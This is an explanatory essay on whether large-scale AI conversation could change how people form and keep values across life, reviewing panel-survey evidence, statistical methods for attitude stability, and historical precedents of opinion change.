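# Could AI persuasion at scale change how people form and keep their values over a lifetime?

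## What the question asks

People change their political and moral attitudes most in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less afterwards. Social scientists have argued about the exact shape and causes of that pattern for most of a century. Where adults rarely change their minds, public opinion moves mainly because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT now reach more than a billion people, young and old, and will discuss almost any moral or political question with them. Constant conversation with these systems could conceivably change how people form their values, or how long they keep them.

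### Attitudes and values

An attitude is a person's evaluation of a particular object, such as a policy, a party or a group of people. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick define it as a latent predisposition to respond for or against the object. "Latent" means that researchers can't observe the attitude directly and have to infer it from the answer a person gives on the day of the survey.

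A value is a broader goal, such as security or independence, that a person ranks against other goals and applies across situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, makes the ranking part of the definition. Nearly everyone cares about both security and independence, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with similar motivations side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. The circle can be summarized as two oppositions between groups of values. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, or care for the people one is close to, and universalism, or concern for all people and for nature), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism,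 the tenth value, shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Researchers have found this structure in samples from 67 nations, though individuals within those nations rank the values very differently.

Values help to predict attitudes. In 2002–3 the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who ranked conformity and tradition highly tended to disagree, and those who ranked universalism or hedonism highly tended to agree. But an attitude can change while the values beneath it stay the same. Someone who prizes security may stop supporting street cameras after learning that they do not reduce crime. A change in how someone ranks their values would matter more, since it would bear on many attitudes at once. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) makes the same distinction between changed verdicts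 and changed priorities, and found that talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities.

The European Social Survey (2023) notes in the background to its questionnaire that survey researchers make little distinction in practice between values and attitudes, and usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work. Much of the older evidence on lifelong "values" is therefore evidence about attitudes.

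### Rival accounts of change over a lifetime

In 1998 the psychologists Visser and Krosnick compared the competing accounts in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people are very open to change in early adulthood, and their openness then drops sharply and stays low. Young adults can vote, enlist or start full-time work for the first time, and they have to form opinions on many things at once. The psychologist David Sears, whose 1983 statement of the idea appears in the essay *How are an individual's political values formed?*, added that even at the most vulnerable age, people do not change without substantial pressure. When a pressure such as an unpopular war affects a large share of young people at the same time, it can have a lasting effect on their generation's attitudes.

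Under the increasing persistence hypothesis, openness to change declines slowly throughout life, without a sharp drop. Each relevant experience adds some weight to the views a person already holds, and people gradually settle among others who think as they do. The life stages hypothesis predicts a second period of openness in old age, so that attitudes are firmest in midlife. Old people lose friends who shared their views, go through changes of role much as the young do, and may become less able to argue back. The lifelong openness hypothesis is mainly about how much people change rather than when, and holds that they remain at least somewhat changeable throughout life. Under the opposite hypothesis, persistence, upbringing fixes people's fundamental attitudes before adulthood begins.

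Most panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions at several dates, have supported the impressionable-years hypothesis, while Visser and Krosnick's experiments suggested that attitudes are firmest in midlife. The impressionable-years, increasing-persistence and life-stages hypotheses all predict that a 55-year-old's attitudes will be fairly hard to change, but they differ about people aged 35 and 80.

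Stability means how well people's true positions at one time predict their true positions later. Visser and Krosnick point out that it depends both on how easily people change and on how often anything challenges them. A man may keep the same opinion of immigration for twenty years because he resists every argument against it, or because he never hears one, and his survey answers would look the same either way. Much of the AI question depends on this difference, because if he has simply never heard an argument against his opinion, it could become changeable once something started arguing with him, even if his psychology stayed the same.

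The evidence is even less clear for values in Schwartz's sense. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, describes a study of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 in which older people gave more weight to conservation and younger people to openness and self-enhancement. The four broad groups of values accounted for only about 4% of the variation in age. The study also compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so it can't separate the effects of growing older from those of having grown up in another era. Schwartz's theory doesn't separate them either, because he expects the conditions in which a person grew up, physical ageing and stage of life all to make older people care more about security, tradition and conformity. He also thinks adults keep adapting, so that people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more.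 *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) takes a similar middle position, in which early experience leaves an imprint but people can still change.

### Generations and cohort replacement

The idea that youth has a lasting influence on a person's outlook owes much to the sociologist Karl Mannheim. In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), he imagined a society in which one generation lived for ever and none followed it. He argued that its members would have to learn to forget, because no newcomers would ever meet the culture afresh. In real societies, each new set of young people provides this "fresh contact". What they absorb early becomes their natural view of the world, and later experiences get their meaning by confirming or contradicting it. On this account, even people who spend their lives rejecting the outlook of their youth still orient themselves by it. Mannheim thought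 that real questioning begins at about 17.

Mannheim did not think a shared birth year was enough to make a generation. Young people in Prussia and in China around 1800 were the same age but had no formative events in common. People who live through the same events may also draw opposite lessons from them. From 1800 on, for example, one part of German youth became more conservative and romantic while another became more liberal and rationalist. Mannheim called such camps generation units. *How are an individual's political values formed?* faces the same difficulty with young Americans today, whose generation contains both far-right and egalitarian camps. So a strong influence on young people may push their views further apart while hardly changing the average.

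Mannheim thought that older adults have fresh contacts too when their circumstances change, as when a peasant moves to town or an emigrant settles abroad, though he considered these less radical than the arrival of new people. He also thought that in fast-changing societies the old become more receptive to the young, sometimes more so than the generation in between is.

Later writers built a theory of social change on this. A cohort is a set of people born in the same span of years. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965) describes a "demographic metabolism" in which a society outlives its members because new cohorts keep arriving, which also gives it the opportunity to change. Cohort replacement is the change in average opinion as older cohorts die and younger ones take their place.

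Support for a policy can rise without anyone changing their mind, as new adults replace those who die. Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and as many young people come of age, and that 70% of the newcomers support the policy, against 40% of those who die. Support then rises by 2% of the 30-point gap, which is 0.6 points a year, or about 6 points in a decade. If the gap were only 10 points, support would rise by about 2 points in a decade.

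Real shifts in opinion could have come about this way or through adults changing their minds. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage; three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, start from this case and write down two models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, the answer at time *t* is the previous answer plus any new considerations, *v*:

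*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)

In the settled dispositions model, it is a fixed personal baseline, *U*, plus considerations that matter only at the time:

*y*(*t*) = *U* + *v*(*t*)

Suppose a conversation moves someone from 7 to 9 on a ten-point scale. If nothing else happens, a year later the person will still be at 9 under the active updating model but back at 7 under the settled dispositions model. Only a lasting move to 9 is a persisting change, meaning a new baseline. A period effect, which reaches people of all ages at about the same time, can occur under either model, but it wears off if dispositions are settled. Cohort replacement can be the main source of change in public opinion only if most adults' dispositions are settled. The American data that Kiley and Vaisey analysed fit the settled dispositions model better.

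### What is new about AI interlocutors

A chatbot can respond to the particular doubt a user has just typed, as often as the user likes, while the same model does so for millions of others. Television programmes and party leaflets can also reach millions of people but cannot reply to their objections, while a friend or a teacher can reply to only a few people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September, roughly one person in seven worldwide. The figure was 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

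Wide use of chatbots doesn't establish wide influence, since a weekly user may only want help with a spreadsheet. But chatbots are unusual in whom they reach as well as in how many. University, military service and the first job act mostly on the young, which is part of the reasoning behind the impressionable years hypothesis. Chatbots are available to people of every age, including those whose views are seldom challenged by anyone around them. And because a few models serve so many people, a student in Lagos and a pensioner in Leeds can ask the same system the same question, whereas Mannheim's young Prussians and Chinese had nothing in common to respond to. The student and the pensioner may still get different answers, since a model can adapt its replies to the person asking.

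### Three possible effects

Nadia, who is 19, and Martin, who is 55, are fictional people who talk to the same AI system most days. The numbers below represent how much weight each gives to security relative to other values, from 0 to 10, now and ten years from now.

| | Nadia, from 19 to 29 | Martin, from 55 to 65 | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 5 → 4 | 7 → 7 | 3 |
| AI shapes the young | 5 → 2 | 7 → 7 | 5 |
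| AI makes them more alike | 5 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 1 |
| AI reopens the adult | 5 → 4 | 7 → 9 | 5 |

If AI shapes the young, Nadia forms different values than she otherwise would have, and Martin keeps his. This could matter a great deal, because she may keep those values for fifty years and her cohort will eventually replace his. But the life-cycle pattern stays the same. AI joins parents, teachers and wars as an influence on people in their impressionable years, and changes only which values they form.

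Convergence is a fall in the spread of values, between people or between cohorts. In the table, AI has shaped the young here too, but Nadia ends up near Martin. Convergence can also happen within a cohort, if Nadia and her classmates grow more alike while all of them remain far from Martin. It doesn't always change the average. If two people at 3 and 7 both move to 5, the mean stays the same. Convergence between cohorts can leave the age pattern intact, since Nadia may still change most before she is thirty. But it would weaken the generational differences that the pattern normally produces, so cohort replacement would bring less change, as in the example where the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10.

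Only adult reopening breaks the age pattern itself. Martin changes at an age when, on most accounts, his values should be stable, and the change lasts. If he were back at 7 by the following spring, it would not count as reopening. Some people have always changed their minds at 55, after a divorce or a new job or for no obvious reason, so one case like Martin's would not be enough. Reopening means more lasting change among people past early adulthood than was normal before. It has no set direction, so although Martin moves away from Nadia in the table, he could as easily have moved towards her. If many people like him moved the same way, public opinion could turn within a few years, without one cohort having to replace another. That would be true whether they had become easier to persuade or had only begun to hear arguments that nobody around them was making.

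## Establishing how much people normally change at each age

In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington College, a small, newly opened women's college in Vermont. Most came from well-off Republican families, while most of their teachers supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Newcomb also followed individual students through college and saw many move to the left, especially those who became most involved in college life.

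The women kept much of this change. Newcomb and his colleagues studied them again around 1960, when most were in their forties. About 60% preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon, though women of their class and education mostly voted Republican then. In a third round in 1984, by Newcomb with Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen, the former students were still more liberal than other American women of similar age and education.

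The Bennington study became the classic evidence for the impressionable years, but its sample was a few hundred privileged women at one isolated college where holding liberal views brought prestige. Many later chose husbands and friends who agreed with them, so their surroundings may have preserved their views as much as their psychology did. Newcomb also had no comparison group of 50-year-olds living under the same pressure. His results show that young people can change a great deal and stay changed, but they can't show that older people would have changed less. To test that, researchers need to ask people of every age the same questions over the same years.

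### Separating change from noise

Krosnick and Alwin made this comparison in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), using panel surveys from the 1950s and 1970s, each of which asked a group of American adults the same political questions every two years. The obvious method would be to correlate people's answers in one year with their answers two years later, separately for each age group. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones.

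Raw correlations mislead because people answer survey questions carelessly, misread them, or have no firm opinion and pick something. If answers two years apart correlate at .48, people may have changed a lot, or they may not have changed at all and the question may be a poor one. The problem is worse when the amount of noise differs by age. Krosnick and Alwin found that people aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers over time than the middle-aged did, but they traced the difference to random error in the older group's answers and found no extra change in attitudes. Without separating out that error, the result could be mistaken for the second period of openness that the life stages hypothesis predicts.

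A third wave of interviews makes it possible to tell the two apart. Noise harms a comparison across four years no more than one across two years, whereas real change has had longer to build up. So the size of the further drop, from the two-year correlation to the four-year one, reveals how much of the inconsistency is real change. Write *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second waves, and so on, and *s*₁₂ for the stability of true positions between the same waves. If reliability is the same in every wave, then:

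*r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

If the three correlations are *r*₁₂ = .48, *r*₂₃ = .50 and *r*₁₃ = .44, reliability is .48 × .50 / .44, or about .55, which means that 45% of the variation in answers is noise. Stability is .44 / .50 = .88 between the first two waves and .44 / .48 = .92 between the last two. The attitudes are therefore fairly stable, and the correlations are low mostly because the question measures them poorly.

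The third equation multiplies the two stabilities together, which is correct only if a person's first position affects their third solely through the second. The assumption is that real changes carry forward and nothing pulls people back to where they started.

The figures below are Krosnick and Alwin's stabilities, corrected in this way, and the ten-year stabilities calculated from them, assuming the effect compounds every two years.

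| Age | Two-year stability | Implied ten-year stability |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | .85 | .44 |
| 26–33 | .88 | .53 |
| 34 and over | .90 to .94 | .59 to .73 |

The pattern fits the impressionable years hypothesis, since the stability of attitudes rises in early adulthood and then levels off. The difference between ages is modest, though. Over two years, stability is .05 to .09 lower in the youngest group than among people aged 34 and over, so the attitudes of 20-year-olds are nearly as predictable as those of older adults.

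Compounding makes the small difference look large. At .85 every two years, ten-year stability is .85⁵ = .44, whereas at .93 it is .93⁵ = .70. Someone who is 18 now will leave the youngest group within the ten years, so .46 is a slightly better figure for them. If opinions follow a bell curve, then among people who are more conservative than average today, about 75 in 100 would still be more conservative than average in ten years with two-year stability of .93, and about 65 in 100 with .85. On this calculation, a quarter of settled adults would cross to the other side of the average in a decade even without AI.

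### Whether small changes add up

The calculation is valid only if changes carry forward. Kiley and Vaisey questioned this assumption by comparing the two models described earlier. Compounding is correct if people update actively, but if their dispositions are settled, a ten-year correlation should be about as high as a two-year one.

Their test also needs three waves. It predicts a person's third answer from the first two:

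*y*₃ = α + φβ·*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β·*y*₁

β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third, and α is a constant. The important term is φ (phi), which divides the predictive weight between the second answer and the first. Suppose a woman answers 4 on a ten-point scale in the first wave and 8 in the second. If she has a fixed baseline, both answers are equally good clues to it, so φ is .5 and the best guess for her third answer is 6. If she has really changed her mind, the first answer is out of date, so φ is near 1 and the best guess is 8.

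Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey. In each of the survey's panels between 2006 and 2014, people were interviewed three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 questions. They found some for most of the others, but φ was usually between .5 and .6, so a person's answer from two years ago predicted their current answer hardly better than one from four years ago.

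One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all 257 had fixed baselines, about half of them, or 129, would have been expected to repeat the new answer in the third wave by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. This question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others. By their estimate, no more than 5% of people made a lasting change on any question.

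Party membership was one exception. It changed more durably than whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, perhaps because joining a party is a public act that other people then reinforce. Answers to all six questions on gay rights, which were intensely debated in those years, also showed some updating. The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of government, and it came almost entirely from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two waves. People in that panel were evaluating a different government, so a lasting change in their answers is weak evidence of how easily they can be persuaded.

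Age made less difference than the impressionable years hypothesis suggests. Of the 108 questions with any updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people updated more on 14 of these, and for some, including general political views and whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of updating after 30. Older people updated more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question few people face at 20.

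These results are weaker evidence than they seem against the compounding in Krosnick and Alwin's figures. Random error also pushes φ towards .5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, because a careless answer in one wave doesn't affect the answer in the next. This effect can be strong. The three correlations in the worked example are consistent with every real change carrying forward, but they still produce a φ of about .59, within the range where most of the survey's questions fall.

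The head count has the same weakness. Suppose a yes-or-no question with those three correlations divides the public evenly, and that the opinions behind the answers follow a bell curve. About 16 people in 100 would truly cross from one side to the other in the first two years, many of them by a small step, since people near the dividing line cross most easily. Counting as Kiley and Vaisey did for the abortion question would credit about 1 in 100 with a persisting change. Their percentages are better read as a floor. (The test also misses some kinds of change altogether, such as everyone moving the same way at once.)

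Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to the same 183 questions. They analysed each of the survey's three panels separately, giving 536 datasets, and tested which model better reproduced all three waves of answers instead of only the last. The settled dispositions model fit better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, with no clear difference in the rest. Among questions that appeared in all three panels, the settled dispositions model fit better every time for 69, and the updating model did so for only three (reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home). Gun ownership is a useful check on whether the method can detect lasting change, since someone who buys a gun normally still has it two years later.

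That agreement between methods is reassuring, but both use the same four-year panels, which leave little time to detect slow change. Vaisey and Kiley accept that lasting changes may be too rare for a single panel to pick up. They also warn that a settled attitude could still change durably if circumstances changed. Their results describe Americans in years when chatbots were not among the influences on them.

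### What longer panels add

In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, the sociologist Philipp Lersch looked for slow change in much longer-running panel surveys from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, some of which followed people for more than 30 years. He added a third model, in which each person starts at their own position and then moves up or down at their own steady rate.

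This model did best on 297 of the 428 measures that Lersch tested. The settled dispositions model did best on 112, and the active updating model on none. So most attitudes change in a lasting way when researchers track them for long enough, though about a quarter look fixed. Lersch also found that attitudes fluctuate widely from year to year, and that people in younger cohorts vary more in how they change.

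Sorting questions by whether people's answers change can't show how much they change, as Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They add that Lersch's results and Kiley and Vaisey's are closer than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. On their reading of Lersch, people changed on average by only about .07 standard deviations in ten years. This average may conceal larger movements in opposite directions, but it does imply that adult populations as a whole moved little on most questions.

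Edelmann and colleagues combined the data from both projects, 609 items in all, and divided the variation in answers to each item into three parts. Stable differences between people, *V*(*D*), typically made up 55 to 70% of it. Steady change by individuals during the panel, *V*(*C*), made up 3 to 8%, and the remainder was short-lived fluctuation and error. Their measure, ω (omega), leaves out the remainder and gives change as a share of what is left:

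ω = *V*(*C*) / (*V*(*C*) + *V*(*D*))

The median across the 609 items was .094 and the highest was .26. Questions about civil liberties, gender roles and religious identity had some of the lowest figures, and questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders had some of the highest. A later version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 610 items and reaches the same conclusion, that adults often change but their changes explain little of why they differ from one another.

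A low ω is compatible with a lot of individual change. Suppose people's stable positions have a standard deviation of 1, and that over a long panel every person drifts steadily by a full standard deviation, half of them up and half down. ω would be only about .08, because a person who drifts steadily spends most of the time fairly close to their own midpoint. In short panels, by contrast, ω overstates change, because some of the trend in a straight line fitted to three or four answers will be noise. A median of .094 therefore shows that the differences between adults mostly predate the survey, but not that individuals stay the same.

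When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview and repeated the analysis, ω was lower for nearly every question. They found more lasting change when they followed people for longer, as we would expect if changes build up over time rather than people always returning to a baseline.

A baseline for attitudes has to allow for both possibilities. Over two years, Krosnick and Alwin's corrected figures are a reasonable standard, with stability of about .85 at ages 18 to 25 and .90 or more from the mid-thirties. Compounding the two-year figures gives adults a lower limit of about .6 to .7 over ten years. The true ten-year figure is probably much higher on subjects such as abortion, civil liberties and trust, where the panels found almost no lasting change. If the two-year stability of 50-year-olds fell to .85, they would be changing as much as people in their early twenties normally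 do, which would be a large-scale reopening of adult attitudes.

The baseline also has to match the people and the subject being studied. On more than 80% of questions in the American panels, lasting change played a smaller part for college graduates than for other people. For whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, ω was almost four times as high among non-graduates as among graduates. If graduates and non-graduates use chatbots at different rates, comparing users with non-users without adjusting for education would show a difference in stability that AI did not cause.

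### The stability of basic values

Values in Schwartz's sense ought to change less than attitudes, because they are more general and people rely on them in many decisions. Testing this requires a long panel study that asks about values directly, and few exist. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They used an older questionnaire to build scales for nine of Schwartz's ten values.

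On average, people's scores on a value in one survey correlated at .53 with their scores in the next, and their scores in 2008 correlated at .44 with those in 2020. Measurement noise lowers raw correlations like these, which may be why they make values look less stable than attitudes. The noise seems to be considerable, because the correlations were about the same whether the surveys were one year apart (.53 and .55) or three (.53). If real change were the main reason for the low correlations, the three-year figures should have been clearly lower.

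Krosnick and Alwin's reasoning gives a rough correction. The surveys were two years apart on average. A correlation of .53 after two years and .44 after twelve would fit a reliability of about .55, with a two-year stability of about .96 and a twelve-year stability of about .80. By comparison, an attitude with a two-year stability of .93 would have a twelve-year stability of .65 if its changes compounded. After this correction, basic values look more stable than political attitudes, although the two sets of figures come from different countries and decades.

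The youngest people were again the least stable. The twelve-year raw correlation was .34 for Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, compared with .43 for Generation X, .47 for Baby-boomers and .40 for the generation born before the end of the Second World War. If everyone answered equally reliably, the corrected figures would be about .61 for Millennials and .84 for Baby-boomers, a wider gap than Krosnick and Alwin found over two years. But the sample included only 106 Millennials. The lower correlation in the oldest group may reflect real change or the same kind of error that Krosnick and Alwin found in old people's answers.

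Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered the first. People who stay in a panel for twelve years may change less than those who leave. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied a much larger sample from the same panel, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, most of whom had answered only a few times. They also found that values changed more at younger ages. But Leijen and colleagues attributed the differences between older and younger people mainly to generation, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu found few differences between cohorts after allowing for age and the state of the economy. Because the two teams drew different conclusions from the same survey, claims about generational values deserve some caution.

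Values also become steadier with age in other panels, but the correlations differ in size. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. The average correlation was .69 over the first interval and .77 over the second. These young adults seem steadier than the Dutch respondents of all ages, most likely because the questionnaires differ. The Dutch one measures stimulation and power with only one question each. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier work in which values correlated at only .75 after six weeks, when hardly anyone's values can have changed. Correlations are therefore worth comparing within a survey but seldom between surveys.

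*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people in New Zealand, aged 25 to 75, for three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which were more stable with age until about 50 and less stable after that. This slightly supports the life stages hypothesis.

Correlations measure only how people's positions change relative to one another, so values can shift even when stability is high. If everyone's concern for security rose by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, looked for such shifts in two German panels, one that followed peace activists for 18 years and one that followed a representative sample of the population for 26. They found that all four broad groups of values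 kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Self-transcendence and conservation rose, and self-enhancement fell.

Part of the rise in conservation may reflect a narrower change than the term suggests. The representative panel measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, and many people come to value both more between 20 and 40. Both panels followed people born in the 1960s and 1970s, who had only reached their forties or early fifties by the end, so they provide little evidence about later life.

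The Dutch data do extend to later life. Among women without higher education, the reference group in Leijen and colleagues' model, the importance of stimulation fell over twelve years by about 0.55 points on a seven-point scale for Millennials, 0.30 for Generation X and 0.17 for Baby-boomers. The importance of hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change over time in any generation. Millennials valued hedonism more than older generations did throughout, as we would expect if cohorts differ but adults don't change.

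A fair baseline for values has two parts. Twelve-year stability should be about .8 for adults in general and perhaps .6 for people who start at about 20, though both figures are rough estimates. Average priorities should also drift towards security and concern for others and away from excitement and power, quickly in the twenties and slowly after 40. If an AI system nudged its users in the direction they were already going, its effect would be hard to tell apart from ageing.

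The fictional Martin's rating of security rose from 7 to 9 between the ages of 55 and 65. Dutch men of his generation without higher education also came to care more about security, by an average of about 0.3 points in ten years when converted to his ten-point scale. The model implies that nearly all of them ended up between half a point lower and just over one point higher, so a rise of two points would be well outside the normal range. Nadia's rise from 5 to 6 in her twenties, in the case where AI makes the generations more alike, would be much less unusual, since young Dutch women without higher education rose by about half a point without chatbots.

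## Checking precedents for changing adults and shaping the young

Governments, schools and news events influenced whole populations long before chatbots existed. These cases show how much people have changed without AI, and at what ages. They also help explain why young people change more than their parents do, a question the stability figures can't settle.

### Why the young change more

One explanation is exposure, in which the young encounter more that challenges their views. The other is sensitivity, in which they give the same new information more weight than older people do. Only sensitivity would make the same conversation with a chatbot change Nadia's views more than Martin's.

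Bartels and Jackman (2013), in *A Generational Model of Political Learning*, set out a mathematical model in which people of different ages can give the same political shock different weights. It covers Mannheim's theory of generations and also Bayesian learning, in which people combine each new piece of evidence with what they already know. In the simplest Bayesian case, an opinion is the average of all the considerations a person has met. After *n* of them, the next one changes the opinion by:

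change = (new consideration − current opinion) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose two people are both at 5 on a ten-point scale and meet a consideration that points to 9. Someone with 4 earlier considerations moves by 0.8, and someone with 39 moves by only 0.1. It would take about ten such considerations to move the second person as far as one moves the first. So even if older adults are less sensitive, a steady supply of new arguments could still move them. (Ten restatements of one argument would not count as ten considerations, at least for a careful listener.)

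To separate exposure from sensitivity, a researcher needs an event that reached both young and old. The political scientist Elias Dinas used Watergate, the scandal that drove Richard Nixon from office in 1974. *Opening "Openness to Change"* held exposure to the scandal constant and found that young adults still responded more strongly. Dinas's earlier doctoral thesis, *The Impressionable Years* (2010), found that three major political events affected young adults much more than older people. It also found that voting strengthened people's existing preferences only when they were young, although the act is the same at any age.

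These results favour sensitivity, but exposure matters too. Dinas found that growing up in a political family can make young people more likely to abandon their parents' party, because they talk about politics in new settings and meet opposing views there. The Watergate findings also don't show why the young were more sensitive. Young people had spent fewer years forming a view of Nixon and the presidency, so under the Bayesian account they would be more sensitive even if youth were not a special period.

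A later event gives a better idea of how much attitudes shift at different ages. In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and huge protests followed across the United States. *Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) measures how far each age group then turned against the police, using survey responses from more than 300,000 White Americans, collected weekly from mid-2019 to the end of 2020. It reports a shift of 0.36 standard deviations among people aged 18 to 24, 0.18 at ages 25 to 34, 0.10 at 35 to 49, and 0.05 at 50 and over. Among older people the change also faded within about half a year.

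The averages combine a shift of 0.56 standard deviations among young Democrats with one of only 0.04 among young Republicans. Young Republicans also turned against the police at first, but they soon moved back. In a separate panel that followed the same people from 2016 to 2024, Democrats under 30 lowered their ratings of the police by 15 points more than older Democrats on a 100-point scale, and 11 points of that gap remained four years later. The event therefore had a lasting effect on part of a generation and divided it from the rest, much as Mannheim's idea of generation units would suggest.

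Keskintürk also checked whether the young had simply seen more of the news coverage. The results held when he compared younger and older people who got their news from similar sources, and people in districts with many protests did not respond differently. But young people became much more likely than older people to name race or policing among the country's most important problems. This kind of attention falls between exposure and sensitivity, because the young may have thought more about news that was equally available to everyone. The pandemic and the presidential election may also have affected the age groups differently in those months.

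### When adult opinion moved fast

American opinion on homosexuality became much more liberal over about three decades, so it is one of the best cases for studying change among adults. Researchers disagree about how it happened. Most have compared surveys of different people taken in different years. Andersen and Fetner (2008) studied Canadian and American cohorts from 1981 to 2000 and suggested that views of homosexuality were a rare exception to the rule that attitudes settle with age. Others used similar surveys and concluded that cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, was crucial.

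Ekstam's *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan* followed individuals instead, using the same American panels from 2006 to 2014 that Kiley and Vaisey analysed. Over four years, answers on same-sex marriage correlated at .70 and answers on whether homosexual relations are wrong at .72, compared with .59 for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Stability also rose with age. In Ekstam's model, the coefficient linking a person's first answer on same-sex marriage to their answer four years later was about .61 for an 18-year-old and .79 for an 80-year-old.

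The rise with age was close to a straight line, which fits increasing persistence better than a sharp drop in openness after 30. The result is not very firm, since it appeared in only two of the three panels when Ekstam analysed them separately. Each panel also lasted only four years, so the 80-year-olds may have been steadier because of when they grew up rather than because of their age. Ekstam thinks this is unlikely, reasoning that a more accepting society would have unsettled older people's views the most.

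Ekstam's finding and the studies that found change within cohorts can both be right, because a shift that everyone shares doesn't affect correlations. In these panels, average support for same-sex marriage rose by about .07 on a 0-to-1 scale in four years, while people mostly kept their places relative to one another.

That rise can't have come from cohort replacement, because a panel contains the same people throughout. It was roughly 0.18 standard deviations in four years, compared with the 0.07 in ten years that Edelmann and colleagues calculated for a typical attitude. Ekstam also reports that the panels moved about as far as the general population did in the same period, so most of the movement in those years must have come from adults changing their answers. Ekstam takes the overall results as support for cohort replacement, which may well have contributed a good deal over the full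 three decades.

This is the clearest precedent for a large change in adult opinion without coercion. It does not fully establish that adults' values can reopen, because the average for the whole panel could hide a big shift among people in their twenties and a small one among pensioners. We also can't tell from the panels what changed people's minds, so they don't show that any single source of arguments could have done the same.

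### When adults' circumstances change

If adults' views are stable only because their circumstances are, getting married or losing a job should change their politics. Keskintürk (2024) tested this in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, using four long-running panel surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. The study covered 40 measures of political attitudes and six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement.

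The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among people who went through an event with the change among similar people who did not:

effect = change among people with the event − change among people without it

Suppose support for a policy rises from .40 to .46 among people who marry, and from .41 to .46 among comparable people who stay single. The effect of marriage is .06 − .05, or .01. Subtracting the single group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as an election. Keskintürk matched the groups on age, sex, education, birth cohort and migration background.

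Across 240 combinations of event and attitude, the median effect was about .01 of the scale, the same as the invented figure, and only seven effects were above .05. The largest came after a first job, when people trusted others less and took a harder line on immigration. These effects were concentrated among people who started work at the usual age or earlier, and Keskintürk suspects that they partly reflect growing up.

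The averages could be near zero because people changed in opposite directions, but the results are still evidence against the simplest form of the exposure explanation, in which any disruption to a settled life makes a person's views more likely to change. They don't rule out a weaker form, in which disruption changes views when it brings new political arguments, because many of these events bring few. People tend to marry someone who already agrees with them, and retirement doesn't usually expose them to new arguments about taxes.

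Unemployment bears more directly on politics. *Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* used a Dutch panel that ran from 2008 to 2025 and compared people's views after they lost a job with the earlier trend in those views. Unemployment increased support for redistribution among people in early adulthood, but not later in life. This could mean that younger people are more sensitive to the same event, but losing a job may also be a different experience at different ages. A 50-year-old may have savings, severance pay and a clear idea of what unemployment is like, while for a 22-year-old it may be the first serious contact with the welfare state.

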